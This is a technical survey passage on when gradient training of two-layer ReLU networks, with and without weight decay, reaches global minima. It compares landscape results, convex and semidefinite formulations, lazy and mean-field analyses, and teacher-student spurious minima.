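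For one-dimensional inputs without a bias, Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, derive the global minima in closed form. Neurons with positive input weights respond only to positive inputs and the others only to negative ones, so the problem splits in two. Without weight decay, the set of global minima of a wide network with m neurons is unbounded and has dimension 2m − 2. With weight decay, the set is bounded and has dimension m − 2, because each neuron's two weights satisfy |u_j| = |α_j| and their squares must add up to a fixed number within each of the two groups of neurons. Both sets are connected when m ≥ 3.

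An optimizer may not reach a global minimum even when we know what the global minima are. Eshima and Yamada also consider networks that divide their output by a factor that grows with the width. If weight decay is too strong relative to this factor, the all-zero network becomes the only global minimum. In their experiments, the weights then collapsed to zero with SGD, as predicted, but not with Adam, even after a million passes through the data at width 128.

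### How many regions contain a global minimum

Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay*, measure the landscape differently. They divide the space of weights into regions by fixing each neuron's activation pattern and the sign of its output weight, and count the regions that contain a global minimum, including on their boundary. Call one combination of pattern and sign a *kind* of neuron. For data in general position, there are

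q = 4 Σ (n − 1 choose k)

kinds, where k runs from 0 to d − 1. This is twice the number of patterns.

By their Theorem 1, a width of order min(n^d, 2ⁿ)·log(n/ε) is enough for all but a fraction ε of the regions to contain a global minimum and no bad local minimum, for every positive β. A local minimum here is compared only with nearby points in the same region, so the guarantee also excludes ordinary bad local minima.

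The proof uses a coupon-collector argument. Some optimal network has at most n + 1 nonzero neurons, so a region contains a global minimum if it includes all of their kinds. A random region amounts to m independent draws from the q kinds, and q·ln((n + 1)/ε) draws include all n + 1 needed kinds with probability at least 1 − ε. Within such a region, the loss is convex in the vectors |α_j|u_j once the neurons are balanced. Moving these vectors in a straight line toward the optimum lowers the loss immediately, so every local minimum in the region is global.

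The example with inputs 1 and −1 shows how this exponential width is compatible with the absence of valleys at width n + 1. It has four kinds of neuron, one for each combination of the signs of u and α. The global minimum requires a neuron with u > 0 and one with u < 0, both with α > 0. If training starts with |u_j| = |α_j|, gradient flow never changes any of these signs, so we can calculate where it ends for random starting signs.

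| Width | Global minimum | Spurious local minimum | Saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 28% | 3% | 69% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.0002% | 11% |
| 20 | 99.4% | almost 0 | 0.6% |

At width 3 there are no spurious valleys, yet gradient flow misses the global minimum 72% of the time. There is a path to the global minimum along which the loss never increases, but it enters another region by shrinking a neuron to zero, and gradient flow doesn't follow it. Most failures end at saddles where some neurons are zero, and making those neurons nonzero again with different signs could lower the loss. Spurious local minima are already rare at this width, so their rarity gives little assurance that training will reach the global minimum.

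### Orthogonal data

Boursier and colleagues show with orthogonal inputs that an exponential width can be necessary. Let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of positive and negative labels. For weak enough weight decay, their Theorem 3 states that at most a fraction

m·2^(−max{n₊, n₋})

of the regions contain a global minimum. If the directions of the starting input weights are random and gradient flow converges, the probability that it reaches a global minimum has the same bound, at any starting scale. With 100 examples, half of them positive, and a million neurons, this is about one in a billion.

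The optimal network has one neuron that fits all the positive labels and another that fits all the negative ones. By the triangle inequality, using several neurons for labels of the same sign would increase the weight penalty. So some neuron must be on for every positive example, and a neuron with a random direction has probability 2^(−n₊) of meeting this condition. Training cannot create such a neuron if none exists at initialization. Because the inputs are orthogonal, the error on one example does not change a neuron's inner product with any other input. If a neuron is off for an example, only weight decay changes its inner product with that input, shrinking it toward zero without changing its sign.

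Boursier and colleagues leave open how far above the optimum such networks are. For orthogonal inputs of length 1 and weak weight decay, a short calculation, not from their paper, suggests that the best network in a typical region is close. Let y₊ be the vector of positive labels. The ideal neuron for them has a vector |α|u of length about ‖y₊‖. Suppose instead that K neurons with positive output weights have random patterns, so that each positive example is on for about K/2 of them. Let these neurons share the example's label equally. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their lengths then add up to at most about

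√K · √(Σ y_i²/(K/2)) = √2·‖y₊‖,

where the sum runs over the positive examples. The same works for the negative labels. A large enough multiple of log n neurons makes the counts even enough for all examples at once. Exact optimality therefore needs exponentially many neurons here, while a factor near √2 needs only logarithmically many. This concerns the best network in a region, and training could still end at a worse saddle.

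### Gaussian data and the size of the starting weights

Orthogonal data are an extreme case, so Boursier and colleagues also tested Gaussian inputs with n = 4, 8 and 16 and d = 2, 4 and 8, labeled by a ten-neuron network. For each setting, they solved the convex problem in 100 sampled regions and repeated this for five data sets. The share of regions with a global minimum approached 1 only when the width exceeded the number of kinds of neuron, which is 64 for n = 16 and d = 2 and 65,536 for n = 16 and d = 8.

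Below that width, bad local minima were much rarer than on orthogonal data, though they still appeared in up to about 10% of regions. Many regions thus had neither a global nor a bad local minimum, whereas nearly every region had one or the other on orthogonal data. In the regions with neither, the lowest point lies on the boundary and is not stationary, so training can continue into the next region.

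A benign landscape does not guarantee that training ends at a global minimum. Theorem 2 of Boursier and colleagues covers n = d ≥ 3 inputs near certain fixed directions, each labeled with its inner product with a fixed vector v. A single neuron pointing along v fits these labels exactly, but neurons in several directions can fit them with smaller weights. If the starting weights are small enough and weight decay is weak relative to them, gradient flow ends with all nonzero neurons pointing in the same direction. The network then fits the labels almost exactly but is not a global minimum. This happens with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m, where m is the network's width, so failure becomes almost certain as the width grows.

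The neurons align before they have grown enough to fit the labels, and weight decay is then too weak to separate them. If any neuron has vanished, the endpoint is a saddle rather than a local minimum, and the probability that none has vanished falls exponentially as the width grows.

In experiments with 100 neurons, small starting weights led to this single direction, and large ones led to the global minimum, which had three directions. Both networks fit the labels almost exactly. The squared length of all weights was close to 2 at the spurious endpoint and roughly 1.98 at the global minimum, so the loss at the spurious endpoint was only about 1% above p*.

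Boursier and colleagues suggest that their region count is more relevant when the starting weights are large. In that case, the network first fits the labels while its hidden weights barely move, and weight decay then starts acting from a nearly random region. They support this with experiments but do not prove it, and their theorem on orthogonal data shows that large starting weights are not always enough.

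Much of the required width is needed because of weight decay. Boursier and colleagues cite work by Karhadkar and colleagues showing that, without weight decay, only a small fraction of regions have bad local minima once the width is of order n/d.

### Quadratic activations

If we replace the ReLU by the square function, a much smaller width makes every local minimum global. Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, fix all output weights at 1, so that the network computes

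f(x) = Σ(xᵀu_j)² = xᵀMx, where M = Σu_ju_jᵀ.

The output depends on the weights only through the d × d matrix M, and it is linear in M. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) uses this to treat training as recovering a matrix from linear measurements. Weight decay is also linear in M, because Σ‖u_j‖² is M's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Training therefore minimizes a convex function over matrices without negative eigenvalues. The width m limits only the rank of M, and when m ≥ d it imposes no limit.

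Du and Lee proved that when m ≥ d, every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict, meaning it has a direction of negative curvature. This holds for any data and any convex, twice differentiable loss. Since the training loss is smooth, gradient descent with a suitable step size avoids strict saddles from almost every starting point.

For squared error, the proof needs only the matrix

G = (β/2)I − Σλ_ix_ix_iᵀ,

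where λ_i are the residuals. G is the gradient of the convex objective with respect to M. A network is a global optimum if Gu_j = 0 for every neuron and G has no negative eigenvalue. The first condition is ordinary stationarity, so only the second remains to be shown.

If the u_j span the whole space, G = 0 at any stationary point. If they do not and m ≥ d, they are linearly dependent, so there are numbers c_j with Σc_ju_j = 0 and Σc_j² = 1. For any vector v, moving each u_j by εc_jv changes M by exactly ε²vvᵀ, because the terms of order ε cancel. The loss then changes by ε²vᵀGv plus a term of order ε⁴. If the point has no negative curvature, vᵀGv is therefore nonnegative for every v, and the network is a global optimum.

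The same argument works for m < d whenever the u_j are linearly dependent. Du and Lee ensure this by adding a tiny random quadratic penalty and requiring m(m + 1)/2 > n. If the u_j were independent, G would have to map m independent directions to zero. That imposes m(m + 1)/2 conditions on a symmetric matrix, but only the n residuals can vary. Because G includes the random penalty, with probability one no choice of residuals satisfies all the conditions. The required width is about √(2n), and the penalty can be small enough that the optimal value barely changes.

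The table compares the sufficient widths for n = 1,000 and d = 100.

| Network | Guarantee | Width | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| any continuous activation, no weight decay | no spurious valley | n | 1,000 |
| ReLU, weight decay | no spurious valley | n + 1 | 1,001 |
| ReLU, no weight decay | few regions with bad local minima | order n/d | order 10 |
| ReLU, weight decay | 99% of regions have a global minimum and no bad local one | q·ln(100(n + 1)) | about 10¹⁴⁰ |
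| quadratic, fixed output weights, weight decay | every local minimum global, every saddle strict | d | 100 |
| the same with a tiny random penalty | the same | about √(2n) | 45 |

### Training the output weights too

In *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, Bartan and Pilanci also train the output weights. Whether the problem is tractable then depends on the penalty. With standard weight decay, it is NP-hard at every width.

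The difference arises because u and α can be rescaled together without changing the neuron's output. A quadratic neuron contributes α(xᵀu)², so its strength is s = |α|·‖u‖². For a given s, the smallest possible value of ‖u‖² + α² is proportional to s^(2/3), which is not convex. With the cubic penalty ‖u‖³ + |α|³, the minimum is proportional to s itself. For ReLU neurons, whose strength is s = |α|·‖u‖, the minimum of the squared penalty is already proportional to s, which is how weight decay became a sum of lengths in the convex program.

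Bartan and Pilanci solve a more general problem with any activation az² + bz + c, input weights of length 1 and a penalty β Σ|α_j|. They collect the neurons with positive output weights in one matrix of size d + 1,

Z = Σα_j(u_j, 1)(u_j, 1)ᵀ,

and those with negative output weights in a second matrix Z′, using |α_j|. The outputs are linear in Z and Z′, and the penalty is β times the sum of their bottom-right entries. Because ‖u_j‖ = 1, the trace of each matrix's upper-left d × d block equals its bottom-right entry. Minimizing the loss over all pairs of matrices that satisfy this equation and have no negative eigenvalues is a semidefinite program.

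In general, such a program only bounds the optimal value of the original problem, as with Max-Cut. Here the bound is exact, because we can turn every feasible matrix back into neurons. We write Z as a sum of terms ppᵀ. A term corresponds to a neuron if the norm of the first d entries of p equals the absolute value of its last entry. If the norm is too large in one term, it must be too small in another, since the trace condition holds for the sum. Combining these two vectors in the right proportion gives one valid neuron and a remainder, and repeating this step decomposes all of Z. We need rank Z + rank Z′ neurons in total, which is at most 2(d + 1). We can solve the semidefinite program in time polynomial in n, d and m for all data, unlike the full convex program for ReLU networks.

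### What the ReLU lacks

The output of a quadratic network with fixed output weights depends on the hidden weights only through one symmetric matrix with d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, where d is the input dimension. A ReLU network has no comparably small linear description, because its convex program needs separate blocks of variables for every activation pattern.

Linear dependence is also less useful for ReLU neurons. In a quadratic network, small changes to dependent neurons can together have the same effect as adding a neuron in any direction, so a missing direction produces negative curvature. Split copies of a ReLU neuron are also dependent, but small changes keep them in the same cone, so one copy must first shrink to zero along the plateau before it can become a neuron with a distant activation pattern.

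Even at zero, the kink can keep a ReLU neuron from reaching the lower loss on the other side, as in the one-neuron example. A quadratic neuron has the same output for u and −u, so the loss near zero is the same on both sides. If the inputs 1 and −1 are both labeled 1, a single quadratic neuron fits both, and gradient descent with a small step finds the optimum from any nonzero start.

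## Guarantees that follow the training path

Another way to prove that gradient descent succeeds is to follow the weights from their random start to the end of training. These proofs derive what the neurons do from the data and the starting weights, so they don't need to assume that activation patterns persist. But they require special data, enormous width, or both, and most leave out weight decay.

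### Very wide networks

In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) proved that a wide enough two-layer ReLU network reaches zero training error. Their network computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_r(w_rᵀx)₊,

where the w_r start as standard Gaussian vectors and the a_r are random signs that never change. The inputs have length 1, the labels are bounded, and the loss has no weight decay.

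The proof follows the predictions instead of the weights. Under gradient flow, the vector ŷ of predictions obeys

dŷ/dt = H(t)(y − ŷ),

where the entry H_ij(t) is x_iᵀx_j times the fraction of neurons that are on for both examples. At a random start, H is close to its average, which is the same matrix M = E[DXXᵀD] that controls how well random patterns fit labels in the sampling theorem. Its smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays above λ₀/2, the squared error is at most e^(−λ₀t) times its starting value, which optimization theorists call linear convergence.

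It remains to show that H hardly changes. H depends on the weights only through the activation patterns, and its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 if no neuron moves farther than a distance R of order δλ₀/n², where δ is the allowed probability of failure. A neuron's speed is at most √(n/m)·‖y − ŷ‖. Since the error shrinks exponentially, the total distance is at most 2√(n/m)·‖y − ŷ(0)‖/λ₀. The starting error has length of order √(n/δ), so this distance stays below R if

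m is at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

When the activation patterns are stable, the error shrinks quickly. This keeps the weights near their starting values, which in turn keeps the patterns stable. The circularity is harmless because the neurons start well within the allowed distance and so never leave it.

The required width is far larger than what is used in practice. Since λ₀ is at most ½, training on a thousand examples needs at least 10¹⁹ neurons, even before accounting for the constant and δ. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability bounds and expected a finer analysis to reduce the required width.

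At this width, the probability that a neuron changes any of its on/off states is at most about 0.8nR, which is less than order 1/n, so nearly all complete patterns survive to the end of training. Kim and Pilanci have to assume something similar (their A2). Here it is a theorem, but for a loss without weight decay.

### Why weight decay breaks the argument

A network that fits every label can still have a regularized loss L far above the optimum p*. In the lazy regime each w_r keeps a length of about √d, so the penalty is still about β√(md) after the best rescaling of every neuron. For n = d = 1,000, β = 1 and m = 10¹⁹ neurons, the penalty is about 10¹¹, while p* is at most 500 with labels of ±1. To get close to p*, training would have to remove almost all of this penalty, which would move the weights farther than the proof allows.

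What happens if training continues with weight decay? The following estimate is not from a published proof. Add the penalty (β/2)Σ‖w_r‖² and keep the output weights fixed. The predictions then obey

dŷ/dt = H(t)(y − ŷ) − βŷ,

so even with a constant H the residuals no longer go to zero. They settle at β(H + βI)⁻¹y. Each neuron keeps feeling a pull from the data, of size proportional to 1/√m, while weight decay multiplies its random starting vector by e^(−βt).

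Shrinking a vector doesn't change its activation pattern, so at first nothing goes wrong. But the data's contribution to w_r has length of order 1/√m and does not fade. It overtakes what is left of the random start after a time of about

(log m)/(2β),

plus a term that does not grow with the width. From then on the data determine the neuron's direction, and there is no reason for the starting pattern to survive. For 10¹⁹ neurons this time is about 22/β, and making the network ten times wider adds only about 1.2/β. So the lazy argument can cover a short run with weight decay, but width can't stretch it to cover convergence.

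### Nearly orthogonal inputs

Activation patterns are also easy to follow when the inputs are nearly orthogonal. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ensure this by studying random inputs whose dimension d is at least of order n². They fix the output signs, train one or two neurons without weight decay, and prove that the activation patterns quickly stabilize. Training converges to a point close to the solution with the smallest weights, at a distance of order √(n/d) when the inputs have equal variance in all directions.

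They also describe an earlier result by Dana and colleagues, who proved global convergence for such data. With high probability, each example activates at least one neuron that can fit it, and once an example activates a neuron, it continues to do so. On the order of log n random neurons are enough to meet the first condition for all n examples.

This is far less than n⁶, but the result requires the dimension to exceed the square of the number of examples, whereas Kim and Pilanci's convex route assumes at least as many examples as dimensions.

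### Infinitely many neurons

Neurons stay near their initial values in the lazy regime but move freely in the mean-field regime, where the theory describes the network by a distribution μ over neurons instead of a list of them. Chizat and Bach (2018) prove in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* that if the gradient flow of this distribution converges, its limit is a global minimum. The result allows a regularizer, so it is one of the few path-based guarantees that could apply to training with weight decay.

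For the loss L, the key quantity is the change in loss from adding a small amount of the neuron (u, α):

F′(u, α) = (β/2)(‖u‖² + α²) − αλᵀ(Xu)₊,

where λ is again the vector of residuals. A distribution is stationary if the gradient of F′ is zero at every neuron it contains. It is a global minimum if, in addition, F′ is nowhere negative, including at neurons the network doesn't have. Minimizing over the scale of the neuron turns this second condition into |λᵀ(Xu)₊| ≤ β‖u‖ for every u, which is exactly the dual constraint from the convex program.

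A finite network can violate the constraint in some direction and stay stuck because no neuron points that way. Chizat and Bach rule this out with two conditions:

- The output of a neuron and its penalty must scale in the same way when the neuron grows. In L, both are multiplied by four when u and α double.
- The starting distribution must cover the directions so thoroughly that its support separates one part of the space from another. The flow moves neurons continuously, so it can't tear a hole in this support.

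If the constraint fails in some direction, there are always neurons near that direction, and the scaling property makes them grow until the network leaves the bad stationary point.

This theorem does not fully cover ordinary ReLU training, for two reasons. First, it requires a neuron's output to be a differentiable function of its weights, which fails at the ReLU's kinks when the training set is finite. Chizat and Bach discuss ReLU networks, but Du and colleagues say that part holds only at a formal level. Second, the theorem gives neither a convergence rate nor a sufficient width. In Chizat and Bach's experiments, networks with a moderate number of neurons already behaved like the limit, but Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) remark in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* that such limits offer little guidance on how wide a network has to be.

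*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing theorems extending the mean-field argument to finite networks with several teacher neurons need exponential width. For some data, this requirement can't be weakened much. On the orthogonal inputs that Boursier and colleagues studied, gradient flow with weak weight decay reaches the exact global minimum only if the width is exponential in the number of examples.

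### Labels from a small network

Many path-based results assume easier labels rather than a wider network. A small "teacher" network with k neurons produces the labels, and a "student" network of the same kind is trained to match it. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is usually the expected squared error over that distribution, as if n were infinite. Without weight decay, the lowest loss is zero once the student has at least k neurons, so the approximation factor is infinite at every spurious local minimum.

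Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that this problem has spurious local minima for teachers with 6 to 20 orthogonal neurons of length 1 and students of the same size, with all output weights fixed at 1.

Their proof starts from gradient descent itself. They ran it until the gradient was tiny, then used exact arithmetic to bound three quantities near the endpoint: the gradient by some ε from above, the curvature by some c from below, and the third derivative by some B from above. At a distance t from the endpoint, the loss is then higher by at least

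t(ct/2 − Bt²/6 − ε).

If ε is small enough, this is positive everywhere on a sphere around the endpoint, so there must be a local minimum inside. A final check shows that the loss there isn't zero.

At the minimum they found for k = 6, five student neurons nearly match five teacher neurons. The sixth points largely away from the remaining teacher neuron, and the other five tilt slightly toward that teacher neuron to compensate. The loss is 0.025, compared with about 3.9 for the all-zero network, and small steps can't reduce it further.

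These minima matter in practice because gradient descent reaches them. Safran and Shamir ran it from 1,000 random starts for each size. The table gives the share of runs that ended near a verified spurious minimum.

| Teacher neurons | Student of the same size | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
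| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

With one extra neuron, 49.1% of runs still failed at k = 19. Two extra neurons were enough at every size that could be tested, up to 20 student neurons.

With weak weight decay, the approximation factor at such a minimum is unbounded, as it is at the all-zero network. For k = 6, the curvature at the minimum is strictly positive, so the minimum persists under a weak enough penalty on the hidden weights. Its loss stays near 0.025, while the teacher's own weights would give a loss of only 3β. Kim and Pilanci's theorem does not cover this case because it fixes n/d and requires a much wider network.

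### Which minima training finds

Huang and colleagues explain the pattern behind these endpoints using a closed set of equations for the inner products among the student's neurons and between its neurons and the teacher's. These equations don't depend on the input dimension. The spurious minima fall into families, ordered by how many student neurons point away from their teacher neurons, and each family has its own loss. In 10,000 simulated runs, the final losses clustered at these values.

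As the student network gets wider, families of minima with few misaligned neurons become unstable first, while families with more of them can persist. With a 17-neuron teacher, runs with 17 or 18 student neurons still ended at several of the predicted loss levels, but almost all runs with 19 ended near zero loss.

In *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Arjevani (2023) studies students and teachers with d neurons in d dimensions. The paper compares "hidden" minima, which standard gradient methods have never reached from the usual random starts, with the spurious minima these methods do reach. At a hidden minimum, most student neurons are close to the negatives of the teacher neurons, and the loss tends to ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.18 as d grows. At the other minima, the loss shrinks like 1/d. For d = 100, the leading terms give a loss of about 0.14 at a hidden minimum and 0.003 at one of the others.

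The two types of minimum have nearly the same curvature, so sharpness or narrowness probably doesn't explain why gradient descent would miss the hidden ones. The second derivatives agree up to terms of order 1/√d, and Arjevani finds a difference only in those small terms. These terms determine the paths of slowest ascent out of each minimum, and the paths out of hidden minima are less symmetric. This distinguishes the two types, but it does not prove that gradient descent avoids the hidden ones.

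In Safran and Shamir's runs, the average loss at spurious minima rose from 0.021 at 12 neurons to 0.033 at 20, even though the loss of each family of minima falls as the network grows. This is probably because larger students end more often in families with several misaligned neurons.

Making the student wider doesn't always remove spurious local minima. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) construct a teacher with three neurons and two-dimensional inputs for which the student has a spurious local minimum at every width of three or more. They also show that, in two dimensions, the student's neurons at a stationary point with positive output weights have at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has neurons, so most neurons in a very wide student duplicate the directions of others.

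Letting the student also learn a linear function of the input directly (a "skip connection") removes the problem. Since (z)₊ = ½|z| + ½z, every ReLU network is a sum of absolute values plus a linear function. Without the skip connection, student and teacher can disagree in both parts, and the two errors can balance each other at a spurious minimum. The skip connection absorbs the linear error, so only the absolute values have to match. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that every local minimum with nonnegative output weights then has zero loss, provided the teacher's output weights are positive, its neurons lie in a plane, and the student is at least as wide as the teacher.

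### Two neurons from start to finish

The whole training path is now known for two neurons. Li and colleagues consider a teacher (v₁ᵀx)₊ + (v₂ᵀx)₊, where v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and the angle φ between them is at most 90°. The student has the same form with weights w₁ and w₂, and gradient flow trains it on the expected squared error under Gaussian inputs.

Their landscape theorem lists every stationary point at which both student neurons are nonzero. Let v̄ be the unit vector halfway between v₁ and v₂, which is called the bisector. Up to swapping the two neurons, the possibilities are:

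- the global minimum, with w₁ = v₁ and w₂ = v₂;
- points where both neurons lie on the line through v̄, in the same direction or in opposite ones;
- points where the neurons lean out of the teacher's plane by equal amounts on opposite sides of it, in three or more dimensions.

Every point except the global minimum has a direction of negative curvature and is therefore a saddle, so there are no spurious local minima. This settles a 2017 conjecture by Tian for angles up to 90°.

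Li and colleagues write stationarity as two vector equations in v₁, v₂, w₁ and w₂. These equations force the parts of w₁ and w₂ outside the teacher's plane to be parallel, so the problem has at most three dimensions. If either neuron lies outside the plane, both must have zero component along v₁ − v₂. That leaves two problems in the plane, which they solve completely.

Training from small weights passes close to one of the saddles. While the weights are tiny, the student's output is negligible, so the neurons don't affect each other. Each neuron therefore turns toward the bisector v̄, the direction that correlates best with the labels. The turning speed is proportional to 1/‖w_i‖, so the neurons line up with v̄ before they have grown noticeably.

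They then grow along it. If r₁ and r₂ are their lengths, then

d(r₁ + r₂)/dt = r₊ − (r₁ + r₂), with r₊ = (2/π)((π − φ/2)cos(φ/2) + sin(φ/2)),

so the total length approaches r₊. For φ = 90°, r₊ is about 1.51. The two neurons together now act as the best single neuron, and the expected loss has dropped from 0.659 to about 0.089.

At this saddle, moving length from one neuron to the other changes nothing, just as for the split neurons in the convex theory. Moving the neurons apart lowers the loss. A separation along v₁ − v₂ grows like e^(μt), where

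μ = 4 sin(φ/2)/(πr₊),

while a separation out of the plane grows at half that rate. For φ = 90°, μ is about 0.60. The neurons therefore tend to split within the teacher's plane, and each one then moves to its own teacher neuron.

Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches the global minimum from almost every start, whatever its size, though without a rate. For small starting weights they also prove that it approaches the saddle, with probability at least 1 − 6e^(−cd) for Gaussian starts. How long it stays there depends on how far apart the neurons were along v₁ − v₂ at the start. For Gaussian starting weights with standard deviation σ, the time until the neurons have clearly left the bisector is

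(1/μ − 1) log(1/σ) + ½ log d,

up to a bounded error. This formula needs additional conditions on the signs and sizes of the starting weights, which hold only with some constant probability. In simulations with σ = 10⁻⁴ and unrestricted random starts, the escape time grew with log d at a slope between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the predicted ½.

Training succeeds here even though assumption A2 would fail. In high dimension, a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to the teacher's plane, so each neuron turns by almost 90° to reach its final position. On a sample of Gaussian inputs, that turn would almost certainly change the neuron's starting pattern.

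The theorem can't extend to all larger teachers. Safran and Shamir's minima rule out extending it to six orthogonal neurons, and the planar teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues shows that it can fail with only three neurons if their directions are unfavorable.

### A linear target with both layers trained

Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, use an even simpler target, a linear function aᵀx, but they train the output weights too and work with a finite training set. Two neurons can represent the target exactly, because z = (z)₊ − (−z)₊. Their network is

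v₁(w₁ᵀx)₊ − v₂(w₂ᵀx)₊,

with v₁ and v₂ positive at the start.

The expected loss has a continuum of bad stationary points, at

v₁w₁ = (c + 1)a and v₂w₂ = ca, for any c > 0 or c < −1.

For c > 0, both neurons are on for the same inputs, and their difference is (aᵀx)₊. The network is correct wherever aᵀx is positive and outputs zero everywhere else. Its loss is ¼‖a‖², half that of the all-zero network. For c < −1, the network is instead correct where aᵀx is negative and outputs zero where it is positive.

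These saddles are not strict, so the usual theorems about avoiding saddles don't apply, and gradient descent can end at them. In one run with the output weights fixed at 1 and −1, the neurons started near 1.5a and stopped at a and 2a.

Small random starting weights prevent this. Tinaz and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Ce^(−cd), the neurons first turn toward a and −a, then grow, and then converge to the exact solution at a linear rate. The theorem requires only n ≥ Cd Gaussian examples for some constant C. Every step uses the same examples, so the weights come to depend on the data, and most of the technical work is proving bounds that hold along the entire path.

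The result still depends on the output signs. With two neurons and random signs, the signs match half the time, and exactly those runs got stuck in the experiments. With more neurons, the chance that all signs agree falls quickly. In an experiment with four neurons, no single neuron matched a or −a, but the neurons of each sign added up to one of them.

Of the path-based results here, this is the closest to Kim and Pilanci's setting, with Gaussian inputs and n allowed to be proportional to d. For linear labels and no weight decay, two neurons reach the optimum exactly, without a factor of √(log n). Kim and Pilanci's theorem, however, has to cover arbitrary labels, including random ones that no small network can fit.

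### Training that stops short

Adding noise to the linear labels and using many more examples can reverse the outcome. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) prove in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that gradient flow from small starting weights then fails to reach a global minimum at any width, even if the network has far more neurons than examples and could fit every label.

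The cause is again that small neurons turn before they grow. Early in training, the direction of a neuron u depends on the vector

(1/n) Σ y_ix_i, summed over the examples for which u is on.

With few examples, this vector varies a lot between patterns, so neurons can settle in many directions. With many examples, it is within order √(d(log n)/n) of its average, uniformly over all u. For symmetric inputs and a linear target, only two directions remain, one for neurons with positive output weights and the other for neurons with negative output weights.

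After that, each group acts as a single neuron. Boursier and Flammarion show that both groups then keep their activation patterns until the end of training. One group is active for all examples on one side of a hyperplane, and the other for all examples on the opposite side. On each side, the network converges to the ordinary least-squares fit. This requires on the order of d³ log d examples. The probability of failure is of order d²/n + 2⁻ᵐ, so a wider network is more likely to reach this outcome.

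In terms of the convex program, training reduces the random start's variety of activation patterns to two. These provide 2d parameters for n labels, far too few to fit the noise, and the endpoint is the best network with those patterns. Without weight decay, the global minimum is zero, so the approximation factor is infinite.

The proof needs some artificial conditions. No input may be nearly orthogonal to the target vector, which excludes Gaussian data, and each output weight must start at least twice as large as the neuron's input weights. Boursier and Flammarion dropped both conditions in their experiments, where they trained 10,000 neurons on Gaussian inputs with d = 5. With up to about 3,000 examples, the network fit the noisy labels exactly. With more, the training loss stayed slightly below that of least squares, because a few neurons had failed to align and later fit a few individual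 examples.

This failure can help the user. The network that stops short predicts new data almost as well as least squares, whose excess error is of order d/n, while the networks that fit all the noise did much worse. In this case, a theorem that guaranteed a training loss near zero would imply a worse predictor.

The result holds at every width, but it doesn't contradict the mean-field theorem, which requires differentiable neurons. Boursier and Flammarion point out that neurons can stop covering all directions only with ReLU and leaky ReLU activations, not with smooth ones. So the lack of differentiability is more than a technical obstacle for ReLU networks.

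### The premises side by side

Kim and Pilanci's theorem is also consistent with this negative result, because they hold n/d constant, and with d³ log d examples that ratio would grow without limit as d increases. They also assume that more than half of the starting patterns survive, whereas Boursier and Flammarion prove that nearly all of them collapse into two.

Of the routes in the table, only the convex one combines finite width, weight decay and arbitrary labels. It is also the only one that relies on an assumption, rather than a derivation, of how the activation patterns behave during training.

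| Result | Data and labels | Width | Starting weights | Weight decay | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | unit-length inputs, no two parallel; bounded labels | order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) | standard Gaussian | no | zero training error at a linear rate |
| Chizat and Bach | general; differentiable neurons | infinite | cover all directions | allowed | global minimum, if the flow converges |
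| Li and colleagues | Gaussian inputs, infinite data; two-neuron teacher, angle up to 90° | 2 | almost any | no | global minimum, no general rate |
| Tinaz and colleagues | at least Cd Gaussian inputs; linear labels | 2 | small, opposite output signs | no | global minimum at a linear rate |
| Boursier and Flammarion | at least order d³ log d symmetric inputs; noisy linear labels | any | small, larger output weights | no | least-squares fit on each side, not a global minimum if the network can fit the noise |
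| Kim and Pilanci (convex route) | Gaussian inputs, n/d constant; any labels | constant times the larger of m* and a term of order log n | random | yes | loss at most C√(log 2n) · p*, if training converges and A2 holds |
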